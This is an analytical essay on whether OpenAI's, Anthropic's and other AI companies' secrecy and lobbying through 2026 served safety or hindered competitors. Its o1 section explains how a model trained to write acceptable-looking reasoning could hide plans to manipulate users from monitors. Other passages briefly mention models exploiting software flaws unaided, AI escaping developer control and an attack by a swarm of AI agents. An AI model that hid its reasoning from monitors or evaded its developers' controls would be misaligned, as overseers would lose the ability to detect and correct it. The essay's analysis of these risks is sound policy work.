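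The details that OpenAI withheld fit his account. Kahn says they included the number of chips and the model's carbon footprint. The carbon footprint wouldn't help anyone make a weapon, but a competitor could use it to estimate how much computing power the model had needed. OpenAI was also selling access to a model that, by Kahn's account, people could still use to find ways of making explosives or improvised chemical weapons from household products. OpenAI watched for misuse and could cut customers off, so selling access wasn't necessarily reckless, but the company was more willing to accept some danger from its customers than to tell its rivals how large the model was.

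Secrecy about methods also harms safety in some ways. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told The Verge that people need to know what went into a model to judge where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. Sutskever agreed there was "merit" in letting more people study models, and said OpenAI had given some academic and research institutions access for that reason. In the technical report, OpenAI also promised to show further details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. A company interested only in keeping its lead would have had little reason to make that promise, although OpenAI would choose the advisers.

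Vincent suggests copyright as another possible reason. Much of the text that developers train on is probably under copyright, and naming the sources would help anyone who wanted to sue. When The Verge asked about this, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI hid it for much the same reason it hid how many parameters (weights) the model has. He didn't reply when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

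How carefully OpenAI released GPT-4 also bears on how much safety influenced its decisions. OpenAI researchers told Kahn that they had spent about six months after the initial training making the model safer and easier to use. But Tasha McCauley, a member of the board that briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023, later agreed under oath that one of the incidents behind the firing was Altman's failure to tell the board about a test of GPT-4 in India. The test had gone ahead without a review by a joint safety board. Heath (2026) published this testimony in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, among his highlights from the evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

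### What the lawsuit brought out

When Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, he claimed that it kept GPT-4's details secret for commercial reasons and not for safety, The Decoder reported. The case, Musk v. Altman, made public many private emails and text messages, some before the trial and some during it in the spring of 2026. People are usually more candid in such messages than in interviews. But lawyers chose which ones to show a jury, and Musk owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

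AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. The court therefore never ruled on why OpenAI had become secretive.

In an email exchange from January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He forwarded the discussion to Andrej Karpathy, a researcher he had hired away from OpenAI to work at Tesla. Karpathy agreed, and wrote that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google but kept doing its research in the open, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the exchange as exhibit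 749.

Karpathy's objection applies to any useful research, however harmless, so it is an argument about competition. But it is weak evidence of what OpenAI decided, because he no longer worked there. For the people in this exchange, beating Google was also supposed to be a safety measure. As early as May 2015, Altman told Musk, in a message included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In September 2017 Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI existed partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis might create one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that equals or surpasses people.) The 2016 emails mixed competition and safety in the same way.

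Someone who sincerely held this view would hide research from Google for the sake of safety. The view is also convenient for OpenAI, because it makes whatever helps the company seem good for the world. In July 2017, Musk gave a reason for secrecy that was less tied to OpenAI's success. He warned Sutskever and Brockman that China would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and Brockman agreed.

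An email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022 is much harder to explain by safety concerns. Willison (2026) reproduces part of it from the case. Altman wanted to build a language model about as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020, but small enough to run on an ordinary person's computer. He wanted to give it away soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion that summer. Altman wrote that such a release would generally discourage others from releasing similarly capable models, and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded".

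Altman's remark about funding is what one would expect from a company using openness to hurt its competitors. The plan could also be defended on safety grounds, since OpenAI might have decided by then that a model like GPT-3 was harmless, and fewer well-funded laboratories might mean less of a race. But Altman made neither point in the passage, and publishing such a model could not have kept models of that strength out of the wrong hands.

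Other messages from 2022 suggest that this was more than a passing thought. According to Heath, Sutskever complained to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that its open-source effort was "def not going far enough to really hurt stability". Murati wanted OpenAI to reach as many software developers as possible, and thought this would improve its chance of keeping its lead and "reducing competition". But she didn't want to rush out a release in a couple of weeks because of a rumour about Stability, and wrote that doing so was "not in line at all with my motivations". That October, Altman suggested that OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to fund competitors.

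These messages show that OpenAI's leaders considered giving models away, partly to hurt rivals, but not why the company kept its best models closed. Sutskever could have wanted both to publish a weak model to hurt Stability and to withhold a strong one because he thought it dangerous. OpenAI had still not released the model Altman described when it launched ChatGPT that November. But people who judged a possible release by its effect on competitors probably also considered competitors when they decided what to withhold.

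### The hidden reasoning of o1

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Customers could see the answer and a summary of the reasoning but not the reasoning itself. In its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI said it decided to hide the reasoning after weighing user experience, its competitive advantage, and the possibility of monitoring the model by reading its reasoning.

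The argument about monitoring is that a model's written reasoning may reveal something its answer conceals, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This works only if the developer doesn't train the reasoning to look acceptable, because the model may then learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly. But reasoning that hasn't been trained this way may contain things OpenAI would not want to show customers, so it withheld the text.

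The safety argument is a good reason to leave the model's reasoning alone, but a weaker reason to hide it. OpenAI could have shown the reasoning to customers who accepted a warning, and outside researchers would need to see it to check for manipulation themselves. Competition explains the hiding more directly. Written solutions to hard problems are excellent material for training another model, and anyone with an account could have collected them. The safety argument was probably sincere, but I expect OpenAI would have hidden the reasoning even without it.

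### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it was too good at hacking. Instead it gave selected organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic recalled in a later post about the model's work on cryptography that it had shown the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities without human help.

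Anthropic already kept its models' weights and methods private, but here it also withheld a product that people wanted to buy. A company trying to earn as much as possible from its lead would normally sell access to its best model, so this decision is better evidence of concern for safety than OpenAI's silence about the size of GPT-4.

Critics also called the decision marketing. News that a product is too powerful to sell is excellent publicity, and Anthropic was heading for a stock-market listing. If the danger was mostly invented, an outside review of the evidence should have found little to support it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published such a review in June 2026, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much more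 useful in practice for finding them.

So Anthropic did not make up the danger, though it may have overstated part of it. Epoch AI confirmed the part that matters more to criminals, who can already look up plenty of known flaws but have to turn one into a working attack. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to general customers, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A company worried about hacking would wait for such safeguards before selling a model like this widely, but a company that wanted a couple of months of publicity might have done the same.

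Anthropic also stood to gain commercially from the restriction. With fewer users, rivals had fewer chances to collect the model's outputs and train on them, and the organizations Anthropic selected might become loyal customers. I think safety explains the restriction better, but the commercial motive helps explain why Anthropic emphasized the restriction so much.

OpenAI made a similar choice that September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI planned to limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers at first and release the rest of the model broadly. It was also preparing to sell shares, so it may have seen the same danger as Anthropic or the same opportunity. But a company that wants its caution to match the danger should limit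 only the hazardous abilities, as OpenAI planned to do.

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

In August 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because AI that helps build its successors might improve faster than people can learn to control it. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

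METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers had to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That explanation fits both motives. Information that helps other developers move faster reduces Anthropic's lead and speeds up a race that, two months earlier, Dario Amodei had called on everyone to slow down. Outsiders could not tell from the redactions which of these effects worried the company more.

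Anthropic let METR, an outside evaluator, see how much computing power it used in each kind of training and how its unreleased models scored on tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR describing this access as "unprecedented". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) A company that cared only about secrecy would not have let outsiders see any of this. Anthropic also agreed that METR could tell the public when it had redacted something and whether the conclusions depended on it.

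METR has used its freedom to criticize Anthropic before. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, for example, to how much the company had inferred from a small survey of how people used its models.

Anthropic seems to have held back less in the spring. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage people's work, in March, the company showed it five passages cut from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. The comparison with the autumn investigation isn't quite fair to Anthropic, because that investigation was about how fast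 the company improves its models, and almost any good evidence on that would interest a competitor.

However, competitors would have learned very little from one detail that Anthropic left out of its public risk report that August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

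Neither safety nor competition is a good reason to leave out a sentence admitting that the true figure might be above two, because it doesn't teach anyone how to build a model. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid alarming people or to keep the public version short. The number mattered because the company's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build, and said it had not observed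 the required speed-up from current models.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Legislators could read it in private, so Anthropic could comply without helping a competitor. If the company fought the subpoena, it would be harder to believe that it was worried only about other developers.

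### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had promptly told the American government. They named no algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

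Five months earlier, in July, Anthropic had by contrast openly described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified form of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic pointed out that neither attack affected any system in use. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced an attack on newer encryption standards, and that independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Anthropic published papers on that work too.

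Of all the cases, this is the closest to a controlled comparison, because the same company, doing the same kind of research, published the attacks that threatened nobody and withheld the one that affected systems in use. A company trying mainly to hide its abilities from competitors would have had reason to keep all the attacks secret, and one that wanted only publicity would have given details of the withheld attack, which was the most impressive.

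The companies also shared information with some outsiders and consulted the government about what to disclose and when. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed but he couldn't give details. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Both companies also said they would move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They would be unlikely to do that much work for a danger they didn't believe in.

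Their secrecy still had drawbacks. Caputo and colleagues describe a week in which cryptocurrencies plunged and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. The companies also cannot expect to keep the weaknesses secret for long, since they admit that laboratories outside America are doing such research too. They can only hope to give others time to change their systems, as OpenAI had hoped to do with GPT-2, though this time the people they were warning had a replacement ready.

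Safety explains this case better than competition does, but it explains some parts better than others. The companies said they would strengthen the safeguards that stop both their commercial and their internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Safety explains this well, since a company that only wanted to hold back outsiders would not have restricted its internal models. The decision to withhold the dates of the discoveries is harder to explain. The dates might show an adversary or a competitor how quickly a similar model could find the same weaknesses. But without them, nobody outside the companies and the government can check whether the companies reported the weaknesses as promptly as they say.

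## Evidence on what the companies lobbied for

Lobbying is better evidence than withholding a model of whether a company wants to hinder other companies, because a company that lobbies is also trying to decide what others may do, not just what to do with its own product. If the charge is right, incumbents should ask for rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. If they mostly oppose or dilute rules, that may also be capture, but of the kind that leaves the public with weak laws. A company that asks for rules that fall mainly on itself fits neither kind.

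The form of a request also matters as evidence. An executive can call for regulation in a speech without accepting any specific burden. Taking a position on a bill is a greater commitment, and a confidential draft written for legislators probably best shows what the company would settle for.

### From licences to disclosure

Sam Altman's request to the Senate in May 2023 for a licensing agency comes closest to what Ng and Howard feared, but the burden on newcomers would have depended on the threshold for needing a licence. If only models stronger than GPT-4 had needed one, OpenAI might well have been the first applicant. Altman was not backing a particular bill, so his request did not commit OpenAI to much.

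The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* reported that by the end of that year, technology leaders who called for regulation were also lobbying hard for rules that favoured them, though they didn't all want the same rules. In Europe, some wanted weaker ones. Wei and colleagues heard, for example, about lobbying for a higher computing threshold in the AI Act, which would have exempted more of the companies' own models from its stricter duties.

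California's SB 1047 was an early test of how the companies would respond to a safety bill with real costs. In 2024 it was opposed by OpenAI and Google, which sold closed models, and by Meta, which gave its models away, while Anthropic's position shifted. If strict rules had suited the closed companies, OpenAI and Google should have welcomed a bill that Meta would struggle with. They may have preferred a federal licence to a state law, but their opposition is still evidence against the idea that they wanted any regulation they could get.

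The strictest state bills have generally failed, while modest ones that resemble industry practice have become law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study covering developments through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. Lobbying may be part of the reason, but legislators also find it easier to pass a law that companies already follow.

In 2025 the debate turned to pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. OpenAI asked for it, and a draft Senate bill would have barred states from passing AI laws for ten years. Such a ban would have eased regulation for AI companies of every size, so it is better evidence that OpenAI wanted weak regulation than that it wanted rules to keep out competitors.

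Dario Amodei opposed the freeze, arguing that AI would change too much in ten years and that regulators might have no active oversight in the meantime, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. He asked for a federal rule that would make developers of the most capable models publish how they test them, reduce the risks and decide on a release. He pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies voluntarily. His rule would therefore have required very little extra from the three leading laboratories.

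SB 53, the milder California law that Anthropic backed later that year, was similar. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want this kind of law. The new costs would fall on large developers that had never adopted these practices or that wanted to abandon them, which could one day include Anthropic. A company that tests carefully loses money if a competitor skips the tests, so it benefits when the law requires them of everyone. But this is also an ordinary reason for safety laws, and it doesn't show that Anthropic supported this one to hurt anyone.

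### Three designs for a regulator

In June and July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published detailed proposals for regulation. During the same weeks, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports, the US government twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The companies could no longer assume that the government would leave them alone if no new law passed.

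OpenAI released its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on AI and the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Amodei thought the order was too weak. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research.

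Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out the company's terms for a federal law. Developers would have to publish their safety policies and summaries of their test results, as California and New York already required. They would also have to publish regular reports on their overall risk and hire independent evaluators. The company wanted pre-emption to be "surgical", overriding state law only on the safety functions that the federal law covered.

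On 14 July Demis Hassabis proposed a "Frontier AI Standards Body". Axios compares his plan with Amodei's and Altman's by the existing organization that each one resembles:

| Proposed by | Existing model | Who would decide | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency | Could block a release from the first day |
| Hassabis | FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers | A body that the industry funds and the government oversees | Voluntary reviews at first, perhaps compulsory later |
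| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency | An American-led forum that certifies countries and companies | Members would have to comply to get access to frontier models and markets |

Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. But all three executives wanted to regulate only the small class of models that could cause a catastrophe, so most start-ups would not need a certificate. The requirement would most threaten a company just reaching the frontier, with a model strong enough to need approval but no experience of getting it.

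Hassabis's plan is probably the easiest of the three for incumbents to capture. The companies that paid for the body could influence its tests, and a voluntary period would let them do so before the rules became binding. Google might then help set the standard that a later competitor had to meet. The plan could also fail if the body was lenient with its funders.

Amodei's plan would have been the riskiest for its own proposer. In June he asked for the government to have the power to block models, and within weeks Washington had restricted his company's models without having that power. Altman's plan is harder to assess. It would make access to frontier models a reward for good behaviour, which would turn the leading companies' products into an instrument of American policy. That might give the government a reason to protect those companies, but they would also lose customers in every country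 that refused to comply.

Several of Hassabis's rivals praised his plan, including Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "excellent". Competitors might well agree on a rule like this because they fear the same danger or because they want to make entry harder for everybody else, so their agreement doesn't help much in deciding between these explanations.

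### The letter on open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 roughly matched the most capable models, and anyone could download its weights. The Trump administration considered restricting such models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia organized a letter opposing restrictions, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The signatories argued that open weights create competition between developers and between suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications, and that customers who can download a model don't become dependent on one provider.

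Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run downloaded models, so the letter also supported its business. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the original signatories. Their absence soon became the main story. Google and OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic did not.

The late signatures don't show that Google and OpenAI were enthusiastic about open weights, since signing did the companies no harm and ended some bad publicity. Still, a company secretly working for a ban would not want its name on a public letter that legislators could quote back at it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* notes that OpenAI had an interest on each side, because it backed investment in open AI while selling closed models.

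Amodei gave Anthropic's position on 27 July, three days after Huang published his argument. He didn't support a blanket ban, but he asked for mandatory safety testing, tighter controls on chip exports to China, and action against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Masnick's headline continues, "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good."

Masnick thinks distillation is a form of learning and should not be called theft. He finds the complaint odd coming from companies that trained their models on whatever text they could get, including, in Anthropic's case, pirated books for which it paid authors a large settlement. He also doubts that Kimi K3 could have been distilled from Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been on sale only briefly.

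Anthropic had already written to the Senate's banking committee in June, accusing the Chinese company Alibaba of the largest distillation attack Anthropic knew of. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against foreign companies whose models were "stealing from our great companies". It is unclear whether Anthropic's letter influenced him, but the company was asking officials to deal with a competitor it had named.

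Of everything Anthropic has asked for, controls on chips and distillation fit the charge best. They would fall almost entirely on companies that are trying to catch up, whereas compulsory testing would apply to Anthropic too. They would also protect Anthropic from cheaper products built with its own models' outputs. There is a safety argument for them, because a developer who copies a model's abilities through distillation need not copy its safeguards. But the commercial benefit is so large and immediate that Anthropic would have had reason to ask for these controls even if it thought the models harmless.

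Masnick's headline goes too far in one respect, because a developer with its own chips and research could comply with all of Amodei's proposals and still release a strong open model if the model passed the tests. But failing the tests would hurt an open developer more than a closed one.

The day after Amodei's statement, Mark Zuckerberg responded to the fear of open models by writing that giving everybody access to a "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future in which a few companies and governments controlled AI. On the same day, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the American government to create international tools for slowing AI down if it began to escape human control. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition and that he wanted government, not any one company, to hold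 such tools.

### An agreement to slow down

Amodei took up the petitioners' phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees, so they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could progress unchecked. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

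Anthropic immediately committed itself to the outside evaluators and asked governments to require them at other companies. It thus accepted a new burden before anyone else had to, which it had not done in supporting SB 53. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Altman called the evaluators "a great idea" and wrote that OpenAI would do the same. In November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators had started work and that a White House accord with the industry recommended similar steps.

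The limits on progress are much more awkward. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree not to compete, and companies that agree to improve their products more slowly may be doing that. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would need government support. He also wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". He presumably meant that a careful company wouldn't have to fall behind its competitors, but a slowdown in which no company lost its advantage would also keep Anthropic in front.

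Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had earlier that year secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. Amodei also spoke of a narrow exemption, for certain conversations about safety. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters because companies that only want to warn one another about a dangerous incident don't need permission to decide together when to release their next models.

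Critics of monopoly were no friendlier to the request for an exemption than the Trump administration was. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the request "a ruse", though it also proposes a way to hold talks about safety. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but asked who should set the pace, given that Anthropic was telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion.

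Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued the three companies and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs relied on press reports and the executives' public statements, and had no internal documents. They didn't claim that the safety concerns were fake, and their case didn't depend on it, since they alleged an agreement between competitors whatever its motive.

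If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree to slow down and nobody else does, other companies catch up. The leaders keep their positions only if something also holds back the rest, such as a law that extends the limits to newcomers or controls that deny foreign companies chips. Amodei asked for the chip controls in the same November essay in which he discussed pacing. Someone who feared only the technology would also want both pacing and chip controls, because there is little point in slowing down if a less careful developer takes the lead. His proposals are therefore equally consistent with a concern for safety and with an attempt to protect Anthropic's position.

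The companies could also gain while no law existed. Experts told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and setting the terms of their own safety checks in an unregulated market (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought that talk of extinction also distracted from the use of AI in war.

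### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to a few congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine and said it represented the policies the company had advocated since June. The draft is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than its essays are, because the company wrote it for legislators and did not expect the public to read it.

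Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the companies periodically. The companies could pay the evaluators if the fee didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

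In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluation and override the laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois. But Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

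Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", objected that it didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. State courts and legislatures could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Department could never set its own standards for what counts as safe.

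Amodei's warnings show how narrow this power would be. He wrote that the swarm of AI agents he had warned of in September might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is hundreds of times the draft's threshold, but a judge might not agree that something six to twelve months away is imminent. By his account, the swarm that attacked Hugging Face did very little economic damage, so after an incident like that, the department would have to convince a court that the next one would be enormously worse.

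Axios had reported in July that Amodei wanted an agency with the power to block a release immediately, and the draft also falls well short of that. It would have overridden SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed about a year earlier, although the company's June framework would have put similar disclosure requirements into federal law. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety, but he considered the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

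Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered for the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces his answer and replies point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out newer ideas, such as pacing, that the company was still working on. He promised to revise the section on pre-emption so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure that companies can shut their models down. He said the thresholds came straight from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them.

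He argued that the power to block models is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that "the bar can’t be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to emergency action against dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz answered that officials can get a temporary order against a dangerous workplace without notifying the employer, so the comparison supports a faster procedure than the one Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz also thought that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, and that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He also worried that an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company.

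Cimino's concern about abuse was reasonable, since the administration had already intervened against Anthropic's models without a proper procedure. Mowshowitz also takes the risk of abuse seriously, but would address it by letting companies challenge an order quickly in court. He concluded that Anthropic had put its business interests first. Hashim quotes an earlier post in which Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone.

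If he is right, the draft is evidence of capture but also against the charge. A company that wanted the government to clear away its competitors would want officials to have broad powers to block models. This draft would have made it difficult to block any model, including an American open-weight model that competed with Anthropic's. Cheap, undemanding audits would also have suited a new competitor just as much as Anthropic.

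Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that Anthropic would rewrite part of its draft bill. Amodei's second essay on pacing, in late November, was much stricter. He asked for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

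These terms would burden Anthropic more than the October draft would have, and Mowshowitz agreed with them on both pre-emption and liability. But the essay is an outline for the public, and it followed six weeks of criticism. The next text Anthropic gives to Congress will be better evidence of whether the company has changed its mind. That text may make little progress anyway, since *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as "chilly".

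### Lobbying in public and in private

The public learned of the October draft only through a leak, which is a problem for anyone trying to judge lobbying from published documents. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined a more open channel, the comments sent to federal agencies. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related government notices and extracted the sources that each comment cited.

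In one theory of capture, companies overwhelm officials with technical information that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments alone. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited considerably more research and law. However, the study measured what commenters cited, not whose advice the agencies followed. Earlier research that it reviews found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on the final rules. A company that can discuss a draft with congressional staff also has less need to put its best arguments in a public comment.

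### Which kind of capture each company's record fits

OpenAI's record fits the charge best in 2023 and less well afterwards. Altman asked for licences when there was no bill to support, but OpenAI later opposed SB 1047 and then asked for federal law to override the states. That looks more like a company trying to limit its own regulation than one trying to burden small rivals. Its talks with other laboratories about slowing down raise a separate worry, since such an agreement could restrict competition among the leaders even if it didn't keep new companies out. Altman wanted to leave the decision to government, which would reduce this danger, but he was also willing to proceed before the government had decided.

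Google also opposed SB 1047, and Hassabis later proposed an industry-funded regulator that would begin with voluntary reviews. The proposal initially fits the weak kind of capture, but it could develop into the kind that critics feared in 2023 if the reviews became compulsory and the incumbents had written the tests. Google's signature on Nvidia's letter makes it less likely that Google was campaigning against open weights, though the delay suggests that defending them was not a priority.

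The charge was never mainly about Meta and Nvidia, and their conduct does not support it. Meta opposed SB 1047, and both companies defended open models in 2026, as one would expect if the charge were true, since restrictions would hurt them. Their lobbying, too, served their own businesses. If it led a government to leave a serious danger unregulated, that would be capture of the weak kind.

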